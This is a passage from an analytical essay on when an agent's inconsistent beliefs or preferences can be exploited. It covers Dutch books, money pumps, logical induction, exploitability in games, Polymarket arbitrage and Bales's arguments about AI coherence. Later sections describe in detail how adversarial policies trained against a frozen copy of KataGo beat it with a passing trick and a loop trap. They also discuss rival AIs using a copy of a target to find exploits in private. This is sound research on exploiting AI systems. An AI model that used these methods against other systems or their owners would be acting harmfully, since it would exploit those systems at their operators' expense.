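2. Sell the agent, for 70 cents, a contract that pays whatever the agent's price for the ticket turns out to be tomorrow. The agent considers 70 cents fair.
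3. Tomorrow, sell the ticket back to the agent at the new price, and use the money to pay what the contract requires.

The last two payments cancel out, so the trader keeps 10 cents whatever the evidence is. Reason and colleagues calculate the most anyone could extract this way if there is a limit on what the agent can be made to owe. If D is the largest difference between the current and expected future probabilities of any event, the sure loss is at most D/(1 + D) of the agent's initial wealth. Here D is 0.1, so the sure loss is at most about 9%.

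An observer who can deal with the agent only once cannot use any of these strategies. Reason and colleagues also stress that coherence is local. A model that is coherent about one question, after one history and for one kind of new data, may be incoherent if any of these changes. A small value on the statistic they use in practice does not show that a model is safe, because it is only a lower bound on the possible sure loss.

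### Traders with limited computing power

We can limit how much a trader computes instead of how many claims he combines, but this limit doesn't help with a single bet. Suppose an agent gives 50% to an unproved mathematical statement, and a trader has one second of computing time. "Buy" and "sell" are both very short programs, and one of them would profit. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) makes the general point that the best answer to a single question is the truth, so limits on computation only become meaningful for a whole set of questions. A trader can't write down the answers to an endless series in advance, so he needs a method for working them out.

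The best-known theory of this kind is logical induction, which defines good reasoning about mathematics as reasoning that traders with limited computing power cannot exploit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) starts from the problem that a bookmaker who has proved more theorems than a reasoner can exploit that reasoner. Only a reasoner who knew all of logic would be safe from every such bookmaker.

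*Logical Induction* describes a market in which each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true. Every day the reasoner publishes a price for each share, equal to its current probability that the statement is true. A theorem prover gradually adds to a list of proved statements. A trader is a program that sees each day's prices and decides what to buy and sell. Its holdings have a possible value under each assignment of true and false that is logically consistent with what has been proved so far. The trader exploits the reasoner if, over time, its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay within some fixed bound.

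A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm with this property exists. Several other good properties follow from this requirement. A logical inductor's prices must eventually settle. If the price of some share kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a simple trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60 for unlimited profit. The settled prices are also coherent. And if there is no quick way to guess distant digits of pi, the reasoner should learn to give a probability of about 10% to each claim that a particular distant digit is a 7.

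In the example of the votes round the table, suppose a logical inductor faced an endless supply of such tables, all eventually settled, and kept pricing the tickets at 99 cents. A polynomial-time trader could take 89 cents from each table, and its profits would grow without limit. So the inductor must eventually stop making the mistake. But the theory sets no limit on how long this takes, and the inductor might misprice a great many tables first. A trader who wins a million dollars and then never wins again hasn't exploited the inductor in the required sense. Logical induction therefore establishes whether a reasoner is exploitable in the long run, but doesn't measure how much an observer could win this year.

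Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, prove a result about how much computing power an agent needs to avoid being exploited by a given class of opponents when it makes decisions as well as forecasts. In their theory, an agent faces a long series of choices and considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. To be rational relative to that set, the agent must not overestimate its own rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must also keep testing it, and may continue to reject it only if the promises turn out to be false.

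One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction among the hypotheses before every choice. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid, and receives whatever reward follows. Hypotheses that bid too much run out of money and lose their influence, though a small allowance lets each of them bid again. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if one option at each step can be efficiently shown to yield at least some amount of reward, the agent will earn at least that much on average in the long run. An agent that can always walk away from a money pump at no cost therefore learns to do at least as well as walking away.

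But except in trivial cases, an agent that is rational relative to every hypothesis computable within some time limit can't itself run within that limit. The extra time can be small, since one construction multiplies the limit by a factor that grows as slowly as one likes. Still, if two AI systems have the same limit, neither can meet this standard relative to everything the other might compute. So two such systems can't get from each other the guarantee that people might get from a system that out-computes them, though this doesn't show that either system will find a way to exploit the other.

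### Prices and computation

The theory of efficient markets raises the same question about computing power. The finance scholar Philip Maymin argued in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (2010) that prices can fully reflect all past information only if every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly, so Maymin concluded that markets are probably not efficient. On his account, some profitable patterns will usually remain in past prices because nobody has the computing power to find them all.

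Maymin's conclusion depends on "efficient" meaning efficient relative to an observer with no practical limit on computing power. A market could still be efficient relative to everyone who trades in it. His result is also about how difficulty grows in general, and problems that are intractable in the worst case can be manageable in practice, as Kroer and colleagues found with basketball bets. So his argument gives a reason to expect undiscovered profits, but it doesn't show how large they are or who could collect them.

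Computational limits can also protect the other party to a trade. *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP* (Maymin, 2026) cites a 2011 result by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues about complex financial products. A seller can put bad assets into such a product in a pattern that buyers can't detect without solving an intractable problem. The seller knows the pattern because he made it, so he can exploit even a buyer with a faster computer.

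Prediction markets give some idea of which inconsistencies traders find. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) studied a year of trading on Polymarket, where people buy and sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens. It estimates that traders made about $40 million from inconsistent prices. About $10.6 million came from the simplest case, where the "yes" and "no" shares for one event didn't add up to $1. Another $29 million came from markets with several possible outcomes, where the prices of the outcomes didn't add up to $1. Only about $95,000 came from pairs of logically connected markets, such as one on who would win an election and one on the margin.

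Saguillo and colleagues did not show that prices in different markets were nearly consistent with each other. They first had to identify which markets were connected. They used a language model to sort through more than 46,000 pairs of markets about the 2024 American elections, checked 374 candidates by hand, and found 13 pairs that met their definition. They left out connections among three or more markets. The trades they found also weren't strictly guaranteed profits, because a trader has to buy each share separately, and one order may go through while the other fails, which would leave the trader with an ordinary bet instead of a Dutch book.

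### Best responses in games

The standard measure of exploitability in game theory fits the same definition. The best response to a fixed strategy is the strategy that does best against it. A player's exploitability is the difference between what perfect play would secure and what the player's fixed strategy gets against the best response. For example, if someone plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is always to play paper, which wins half the games and loses a quarter. If each game is worth $1, the opponent gains 25 cents per game on average. Perfect play would break even, so the exploitability is 25 cents per game. In our terms, this is E(T) with every possible strategy in T, and it measures an average loss, not a guaranteed one.

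Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for large games. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) note in *Approximate Exploitability* that one common version of poker has around 10<sup>160</sup> decision points. They trained an opponent by reinforcement learning to beat one fixed player, and used its winnings as an estimate of that player's exploitability. This opponent is an unusually well-informed observer, because it can consult the fixed player's strategy while planning its moves.

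In small games, where the exact answer is known, the trained opponent came close to it. Timbers and colleagues tested it on a player trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method for Leduc poker, a simplified game with very few cards. The player lost 0.72 chips per game to a near-optimal opponent and 2.23 to the trained opponent. A perfect best response would have won an average of 2.39 chips per game, which made the player slightly more exploitable than one that chose its moves at random. The near-optimal opponent won much less because its strategy was designed to be safe against anyone, not to exploit this player. A player's losses to strong general opponents can therefore be much smaller than its losses to a specialist. The specialist needn't be strong in general, since opponents trained to beat the best Go programs can lose even to amateurs.

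In games like chess, where a player either wins or loses, a strong program can score no better on exact exploitability than one that always resigns. If a single clever line of play beats the strong program, the best response beats it every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also looking at how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win. This measure depends on the observer, because a flaw that takes a month of computing to find can be exploited only by someone with a month of computing available. An opponent they trained against their own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, learned to exploit it.

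They compared their trained opponent with an older method called local best response, which looks a few moves ahead and relies on a rule of thumb designed for poker. Both played a large two-player poker game against three very simple players whose exact exploitability is known. The figures below are the combined winnings from both seats, measured in big blinds, poker's standard forced bet.

| Player's strategy | Best possible winnings | Trained opponent | Local best response |
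|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Choose at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Local best response won nearly as much as possible from the player who always called, because its rule of thumb exactly describes how that player behaves. The trained opponent won only about two thirds of the possible amount from that player, but it did better than local best response against the random player. Neither program is the stronger observer in general, although both were searching for exploitable play in the same game.

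Giving a program more options doesn't always help it. Timbers and colleagues report that local best response sometimes won more when it could only fold or call than when it could also make large bets. The best strategy in the larger set can't be worse, since the program could still fold or call every time, but its rough search method led it to choose badly. To estimate how much an unfamiliar player could lose, it helps to run several such programs and treat the highest winnings as a minimum.

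## When does an inconsistency turn into a loss?

The best strategy in a trader class shows how much an opponent could win, but the opponent must also be in a position to use it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the first published money pump, from 1955. A dean has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much higher. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it is more prestigious for only a little less money. But he prefers the full professorship to the associate one, for the same reason. The dean hints that each change of contract will cost $20. After three changes, the candidate has his original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

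The dean can exploit the candidate without being especially clever, because someone has told him what the candidate prefers, he controls all three contracts, and he can make one offer after another. He also wants the money, and the candidate stays in the room. If any of these conditions failed, the candidate's preferences would still be circular, but they might cost him nothing.

### What the exploiter needs

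Bales argues that an AI with exploitable preferences is in practical danger only if other agents know about those preferences, want to take advantage of them, and are able to. If the AI's inconsistent preferences concern a rare mineral, for instance, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them.

The exploiter may not need to know the agent's preferences at the start. Catonini and Lanzani, in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, point out that a bookmaker can discover by trial and error which losing bets an agent will accept. In a financial market, the agent might even assemble the losing combination of bets without a bookmaker. But trial and error takes time, and an agent that keeps receiving odd offers may become suspicious.

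An exploiter's gain also depends on whether they can repeat the scheme. The taxi passenger ends up back in Berkeley with the same preferences, so a driver can sell her the same three rides until she runs out of money. The agent that paid to move a switch back and forth in the Allais example lost at most two cents. By then someone had rolled the first die, so the exploiter would have needed a new lottery to continue.

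A trader's motive matters because inconsistent prices can also make the agent money. The agent that priced rain at 50 cents and no rain at 60 cents loses 10 cents if it buys both tickets, but gains 10 cents if somebody buys both from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Alan Hájek with this observation, which he calls the "Czech Book". An incoherent agent could therefore profit from trading with generous or careless people.

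Finally, the target has to accept every trade. In the encyclopedia's example, someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might take either of two $2 bets but refuse to take both, because he could lose both and have to walk home. People may also turn down very small bets because they aren't worth the bother.

An agent that knows which offers are coming can also plan around them. If the professor realized that he would eventually pay to get his first contract back, he would buy the assistant professorship for $20 and refuse to trade again. He would have paid for something he preferred to his original offer, and the dean would not have exploited him.

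Looking ahead doesn't always help. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, describe a scheme that works because the agent looks ahead. In the dean's office, it would consist of three offers, and accepting any of them would end the negotiation:

1. Pay $20 to keep the full professorship.
2. Otherwise, exchange it for the associate professorship at no charge.
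3. Otherwise, exchange it for the assistant professorship at no charge.

The candidate reasons backwards. He would accept the third offer, because he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and he would take the associate post. So the first offer is a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate professorship. He prefers the full professorship even after losing the $20, so he pays to keep a job he already had.

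If he could decide at the start to refuse all three offers, and keep to that decision, he would lose nothing. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that such schemes in general work only on agents that make their decisions one at a time. An agent that chose a single plan for all its present and future trades would be safe even with inconsistent preferences. Following such a plan is fairly easy when all the offers arrive together, but over a long period it can be difficult or impossible, because the agent has to consider complicated combinations in advance and then control its own later choices. It would be especially hard for an AI system that handles each negotiation in a separate session.

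### Why the exploiter may not know more than the agent

Philosophers who use these arguments to show that an agent is irrational add a restriction that the dean's scheme did not need. Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance and that the exploiter not use any knowledge of what will happen that the agent lacks. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, similarly lets a "cunning bettor" know the agent's odds, but nothing about the world that the agent doesn't know.

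Suppose a fair coin has landed and only the opponent has seen it. The agent sells two tickets at 50 cents each, one that pays a dollar if the coin landed heads and one that pays a dollar if it landed tails. The opponent buys the winning ticket and makes 50 cents. The agent would have lost whichever way the coin landed, even though its beliefs are coherent, because the opponent knew the result and the agent didn't.

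Even a certain loss therefore proves incoherence only if the opponent could have caused it using just what the agent knew. The bookmaker who sold both rain tickets could have, because the agent's two prices were enough to show that it would lose, but the opponent who had seen the coin relied on information the agent didn't have.

The restriction is harder to apply to logic. An opponent who has proved a theorem that the agent still doubts knows more than the agent, so by this test the agent's loss doesn't show that it is unreasonable. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes an objection to using the restriction as a test of consistency: whether beliefs are inconsistent does not depend on what anybody knows. An entirely reasonable agent could still have inconsistent beliefs.

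An agent can also seem reasonable and still be exploitable by someone who knows nothing extra. In an example by the philosopher David Christensen, a man has taken a drug that will make him believe, an hour from now, that he can fly. Both he and the bookmaker know this. The bookmaker can buy a ticket from him now, for almost nothing, that pays a dollar if he can fly, and sell it back to him in an hour for almost a dollar. The man's present belief that he can't fly is sensible, and adjusting it towards his future belief would only make it worse. The drug creates the bookmaker's opportunity, and an opponent who could predictably change an AI system's beliefs would have the same opportunity.

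Gustafsson mentions the philosopher Briggs's alternative, in which the important question is whether the exploiter behaves as the agent expects, not whether the exploiter knows more.

All these conditions are meant to separate irrational agents from unlucky or ignorant ones. Someone who wants to forecast how much an AI system will lose has no reason to impose them, because real opponents often know more than their targets. But without them, the forecaster can't treat every loss as a sign of incoherence. If a trading system loses money to a rival with faster access to the news, the loss reflects the rival's information. If it loses because the rival has proved something that follows from the system's own beliefs, the rival has exploited a flaw in those beliefs, even though the system may have had no reasonable way to find the flaw.

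### Is immunity worth what it costs?

Bales uses several of these points to dispute the premise that advanced AI will avoid exploitation. The argument for the premise is that developers, competition between systems, and AI tools used in development will all push systems to become more competent, and that being exploitable makes a system less competent. Bales accepts that these pressures make exploitable behaviour less likely, but doubts that they would eliminate it.

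Bales's first evidence comes from institutions. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol run a company by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director can have a consistent ranking, but the board's preferences form a cycle. Many companies vote this way despite strong competition. Democracies can develop similar cycles as one government replaces another. Bales concludes that either exploitation must be rare in practice or the advantages of voting outweigh it.

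I find this persuasive evidence that an institution can thrive without coherent preferences, but weaker evidence about how it would fare against a new kind of opponent. Human suppliers rarely have enough control to money-pump the board, because they would have to get the three plans onto the agenda in the right order, charge for each change, and hope that no director remembered the previous meeting.

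Bales also considers whether intelligence might make an agent easier to exploit. Researchers have found that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory, while humans violate them. A more intelligent agent can make finer distinctions and so has more preferences to keep consistent. Bales does not consider this argument decisive.

Some departures from expected utility theory also give an exploiter very little to gain. The theory's continuity axiom rules out treating an outcome as so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% risk. The agent gets a little safety for its penny, so its loss isn't guaranteed. A swindler might ask for £100 and promise something infinitely valuable in return, but as Bales points out, the agent would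 still have to consider whether the swindler was lying, and whether spending the £100 elsewhere would be more likely to achieve its aim.

An AI that was completely immune to money pumps would still be vulnerable to most of the ways people take advantage of each other. Employers use economic power, fraudsters supply false information, investors profit from knowing more, and states threaten force. An opponent who found that an AI's preferences were consistent could switch to one of these methods.

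Against these limited benefits, Bales sets three costs:

- **Effort.** Developers could have used the same work to improve something else. Teaching an AI to reason better about finance might protect it from more losses than making its preferences consistent.
- **Computation.** Maximising expected utility over a detailed description of the world is intractable. A system can manage with a coarse description or an approximation, but then it gives up detail or accuracy.
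- **Changed preferences.** Suppose an AI with circular preferences is designing its successor. To make the successor consistent, it has to reverse or drop a preference that it has itself.

The taxi passenger shows how the last of these could matter. She prefers Berkeley to San Jose. If her successor has the opposite preference, the successor's preferences are no longer circular, but the successor will pay $50 to go from Berkeley to San Jose. By the original passenger's standards, that is paying to go somewhere worse. She might reasonably prefer to keep her circular preferences and avoid taxi drivers.

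Bales thinks the drawbacks of full immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits. He doesn't put numbers on either, and he allows that the effort required might not be a drawback if developers had enough resources to improve everything at once. An agent can also suffer a loss without an exploiter if events happen to present it with the wrong choices in the wrong order, but this gives it a reason to correct only the flaws that circumstances are likely to expose.

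He ends with the weaker claim that advanced AI will be pushed towards avoiding exploitation, most strongly in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. Because such systems will operate among people, they may become immune mainly to the kinds of exploitation people are capable of. This is close to Yudkowsky's conclusion, but Bales reaches it by asking which defences would be worth having. On this reasoning, a system whose developers had only human opponents in mind might have few defences against other opponents. In a footnote, Bales says he has not explored whether "exploitation of AGI by AGI is likely to be different" from exploitation among humans. He adds that an adversary with access to an AI's source code might find some forms of exploitation easier, which would make immunity more valuable.

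### Who would exploit a superintelligence?

People who discuss coherence arguments online have similarly doubted that anyone would money-pump a superintelligence, since money pumps rarely arise unless someone sets them up. A superintelligent system might face skilled opponents in financial markets, or have to negotiate with people while still gaining power. But it could learn to be careful in those settings without making the rest of its preferences consistent.

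One reply is that there may be several competing advanced AI systems, any of which could be the exploiter. Another is that the forecast required only that people not be able to count on an AI's incoherence, for example as a way to shut it down, and not that the AI be perfectly coherent. Both replies seem right to me, but they address different worries. The second concerns what people can do to the AI, and it would hold even if another AI could take all its money.

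A rival AI would still need the things the dean had. Source code, or a copy of the trained system, would help most with knowledge. Suppose only one attempt in 10,000 finds an offer that exploits a flaw. A rival testing offers on the real target would probably give it ample warning. With a copy, the rival could make 10,000 attempts at one per second in under three hours, then approach the real target once. This works only if the target behaves like the copy. The target may have learned something since the copy was made, or it may make some of its choices at random.

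A fast exploiter can profit from small losses. A money pump that earned one cent per cycle would hardly be worth a person's time, but at ten cycles a second it would earn $8,640 a day. Speed also makes some threats more believable. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend their three-offer scheme to extract just over $1 million, provided that the agent's circular preferences persist whatever the options have already cost and that each option is worth at least one cent more to the agent than the next. The agent would accept the first offer, but only because it expected about 100 million more if it refused. It could not expect a person to make that many offers, but a program making a thousand a second would finish in a little over a day. A spending limit, or a rule against buying back what the agent has just sold, would stop many such schemes without making its preferences more consistent.

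Large numbers of copies would also give an exploiter more targets. If a scheme takes 10 cents from a system before it refuses further trades, using the scheme once on each of a million copies would take $100,000. Catonini and Lanzani similarly point out that when members of a population don't share their experiences, each may face only one losing bet while the population as a whole bears the full loss. Copies that warned each other would be harder to exploit this way.

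Copies can lose money as a group even when each one is coherent. Suppose two copies start with the same beliefs and then read different reports about a company. One now thinks the company has a 40% chance of going bankrupt, and the other thinks the chance is 70%. An opponent who can talk to both buys a ticket from the first for 40 cents that pays $1 if the company goes bankrupt, sells it to the second for 70 cents, and keeps 30 cents whatever happens to the company. Catonini and Lanzani cite a general result like this by Chen and colleagues (2015), and explain it by the bookmaker's knowledge of what all the agents have learned. If both copies belong to one firm, the firm has suffered a sure loss of 30 cents, though neither copy has made a mistake.

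### What happens when exploiters compete

Several AI systems might exploit each other, but exploiters also compete for the same victim. In an example from Laibson's *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018), someone who believes that eating an apple will save her life values it at $10 million, but in a competitive market she pays the same price as everyone else. If she believes that only apples from one farm will work, and the farmer knows it, her mistake may cost her a great deal.

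The same holds for some money pumps. Laibson's main example is a consumer who overvalues the present. She has 3 units to consume on day one, 2 on day two and 1 on day three. If c1, c2 and c3 are the amounts she consumes, her preferences on the first two days are:

- Day one: ln c1 + ½ (ln c2 + ln c3)
- Day two: ln c2 + ½ ln c3

On day one, an agent cares equally about days two and three. On day two, she gives day three only half as much weight as day two. She doesn't foresee this change, so a monopolist can sell her a more even split between days two and three on day one, then charge her again on day two to undo it. He sets each offer so that she is only just willing to accept.

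| Holdings on days one, two and three | One monopolist | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The monopolist leaves her with less on every day and keeps about a third of a unit of her original six. When traders compete, she still changes her mind but ends up where she began. Each competitive trade in the example swaps one unit for one unit, so her total stays at six and she can't end up with less on every day.

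Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that in a competitive equilibrium, no consumer completes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with. In such an equilibrium, prices balance supply and demand, and everyone does what seems best to them at those prices. The result holds whatever consumers believe about their own future behaviour, but it requires their preferences to be separable over time, which means that the value of consuming something today doesn't depend on what they consume on other days. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives a different condition on preferences that offers similar protection in a market.

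The result also depends on trading being free. An earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson's *Safety in Markets* (2004), found that transaction costs make losing cycles plausible again, but only for people who misjudge their own future behaviour. In the example, a small fee on each trade wouldn't deter the consumer, because each trade looks worthwhile when she makes it, and she would end up with her original holdings minus two fees. If she had known on day one that she would reverse the trade, she would have had no reason to pay for it. Similarly, competition between taxi drivers would bring fares down towards the cost of driving, but a passenger with circular preferences would still pay for the petrol.

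Competition doesn't prevent every bad outcome either. If the consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units on days one, two and three, competitive trading takes her to 3, 2 and 1. She has more on day one, so this isn't a Dutch book, but by her preferences on each day she would have been better off not trading.

Hidden charges can also survive competition. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to provide. Half the customers run up $60 in fees they didn't expect, and the other half go to $10 worth of trouble to avoid the fees. Competition brings the basic price down to $70, at which the bank breaks even. A rival could offer an account with no hidden fees for $100 and warn everyone about the first bank's fees. But customers who heed the warning are better off staying at the first bank, where the price is $70 and avoiding the fees takes $10 worth of trouble. The rival therefore gains nothing by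 educating them, which Laibson calls the "curse of education".

Applied to AI, the theorem suggests that the number of possible exploiters matters less than how many of them can use the same flaw. If ten rival systems can all see that an agent will overpay for two rain tickets, they will undercut each other until the pair costs about $1, and the agent will roughly break even. If only one system has the agent's source code, that system is in the position of the farmer with the special apples. This application to AI is a conjecture, because the theorem was proved only for consumers.

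The argument also assumes that the agent responds to other people's prices. If the agent posts its own prices and trades with anyone at those prices, competing traders have no reason to offer it better terms. They can only race to trade with it first, and the agent loses the same amount whoever wins.

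## What have machines exploited that people could not?

A rival AI with a copy of its target could search for a weakness in private and reveal it only once it worked. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this to KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained a second program against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new program beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, but it lost to a novice.

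In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and a player captures the group by filling the last of them. The Go program KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves for a given position and estimates each side's chance of winning. The program then searches by playing out promising moves and having the network assess the resulting positions. Each step of this search counts as one visit. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search is about as good as one of Europe's top 100 players, and that with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best humans.

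### A program trained to beat one opponent

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained an adversarial policy, a strategy meant to beat one particular system rather than play well in general. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary program would use its own network. It had the same access as anyone with a working copy of KataGo, so it could run KataGo's network on any position but not inspect the numbers inside.

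The adversary began with a random network. It would have lost almost every game to full-strength KataGo, leaving it few wins to learn from, so the researchers first trained it against an early version of KataGo. They moved it to a later version each time its win rate passed a threshold, and gradually increased the amount of search KataGo could use.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It secured a corner and left some stones scattered in the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Human players would have removed the scattered stones as dead, but under the rules used, the area around them didn't count towards KataGo's score, so KataGo lost. This adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's.

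The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until it had no useful moves left, and trained a second adversary. This one plays badly from the start. In one game on the project website's *Game analysis* page, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% by move nine. The adversary then builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up in a loop. The adversary closes in on the loop from outside, and KataGo doesn't defend it until it is too late to prevent the capture. According to the page, a human would easily see this trap and avoid it.

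| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Second adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patched against the passing trick | No search | 100% |
| Patched against the passing trick | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 72% |

The 97.3% figure comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*, another page on the site, and the other figures come from the paper. Giving KataGo about 2,400 times as much search helped, but it still lost most of its games.

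KataGo's training took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary with fourteen per cent of that, roughly 2,100 days, or three weeks on a hundred processors. They tracked the compute because an adversary with unlimited training could win just by becoming a better Go player.

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, twice played the adversary that beats KataGo and won by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to *Human games*. The adversary was at some disadvantage because it predicted his moves as if he were KataGo, but the team expects it would have lost anyway. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, and a novice beats the adversary.

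### Why playing against itself didn't expose the flaw

When a program plays against itself, both sides have the same blind spots. If KataGo wrongly judges a looped group to be safe, its opponent makes the same mistake and has no reason to attack it. The error does KataGo no harm, like the shopkeeper's inconsistent prices before any customer compares them. Wang and colleagues note that an idealised form of self-play arrives at an unexploitable strategy. Real self-play, they add, tends to remove the flaws that are easy to find, but it is not guaranteed to remove the rest.

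Large loops are also rare. David Wu, who created KataGo, estimated in comments on the online essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that dangerous loops occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. Top professionals produce a notable case only every few years, and it usually makes the news in the Go world.

Wu suspects that the network counts a group's liberties by passing partial totals from each point to its neighbours. This gives the right answer when the group branches like a tree. In a loop, the totals can keep circulating, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times and the group looks safer than it is. When he edited a position to break the loop but kept its other important features, the error disappeared. He was more than 70% confident that a shortcut of this kind, together with the shortage of examples, was the main cause.

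All the top programs tested at the time used convolutional networks, which pass information only between neighbouring points at each layer. Wu's explanation relies on this restriction. The research team later built a Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Transformers don't have this restriction, but *Vision transformer* reports that the loop attack still worked. This counts against that part of Wu's explanation, but the shortage of examples could still be responsible, because the transformer program also learned by playing against itself.

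### What people did with the discovery

Before the attack, the evidence supported the claim that people could not exploit KataGo at full strength. People had found weaknesses in Go programs, including errors in one complicated opening sequence, but developers had introduced countermeasures. One of the researchers wrote in the same discussion that, to the team's knowledge, nobody before them had consistently beaten top programs that used substantial search without replaying particular sequences of moves.

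Then Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to do the same himself. *Human games* lists his results, all achieved without a computer's help during play. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another top program, each at 100,000 visits per move. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on a public Go server. He beat that program even after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a top human would almost never lose to anyone.

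The KataGo network that Pelrine beat was newer than the one in the paper, and the team expected it to be at least as strong. He won because people had learned how to exploit a weakness, not because KataGo had become worse at Go. According to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, the search for the weakness took more than a million games, but Pelrine described the resulting strategy as "not super-difficult" to learn. With some study, a good amateur could use a flaw that it took a machine to find. A forecast that people can't exploit a system may therefore become false, even if the system doesn't change, once a machine finds a flaw simple enough to teach.

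Pelrine's version of the attack also worked better on unfamiliar programs than the adversary's did. The adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, a third program that plays better than any human. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. He understood the idea behind the trap and could adapt it, while the adversary was still predicting Leela Zero's moves with KataGo's network. Even a 3.5% win rate is remarkable for an adversary that loses to novices. A player who won that often against the world's highest-rated human would rank in the top 250.

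### Where Go programs stand in 2026

Wu and other contributors have added looped positions to KataGo's training games. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved because there are too many possible variations to cover. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a new adversary still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developers have since released a transformer network, which AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes as significantly stronger. The attack on the research team's own transformer is a reason not to assume the new design removed the flaw.

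In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a three-game match against KataGo. Pelrine had already beaten KataGo by 2023, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat it.

Shin's victory is poor evidence that people can now exploit KataGo, because the conditions heavily favoured him. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 reports in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that he began each game with a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating during his turns. He lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5 points, mostly by avoiding fights and securing territory, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Both winning margins were smaller than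 the handicap, so KataGo outplayed him even in the games it lost.

The world's best player needed a head start of two stones. Pelrine, who knew about the flaw, had given a KataGo-based program nine.

### A second attack, and a dispute about the score

Timbers and colleagues independently attacked their own version of AlphaZero. Playing Go with its network alone, it had beaten two older programs in every test game. The opponent they trained learned to beat it however much search it used, but took longer to find the exploit when AlphaZero searched more. Wang and colleagues say the 2022 version of this work reports win rates of 90% against an AlphaZero replica without search and 65% against one with 800 visits. They estimate that the replica with 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional.

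Like the passing trick, this exploit came at the end of the game. The opponent kept playing until the board was almost full. AlphaZero then passed, with its network predicting a certain win, and lost under the computer's scoring rules. Timbers and colleagues guess that AlphaZero had encountered such boards only very early in self-play, and that later training had overwritten what it learned from them.

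They add that human players would have removed the dead stones and declared AlphaZero the winner. So whether anybody exploited it depends on which scoring rules count. It threw away winnable games under the rules used in its training but lost nothing under the rules people normally follow. The loop attack is much harder to dispute in this way, because it actually captures KataGo's stones.

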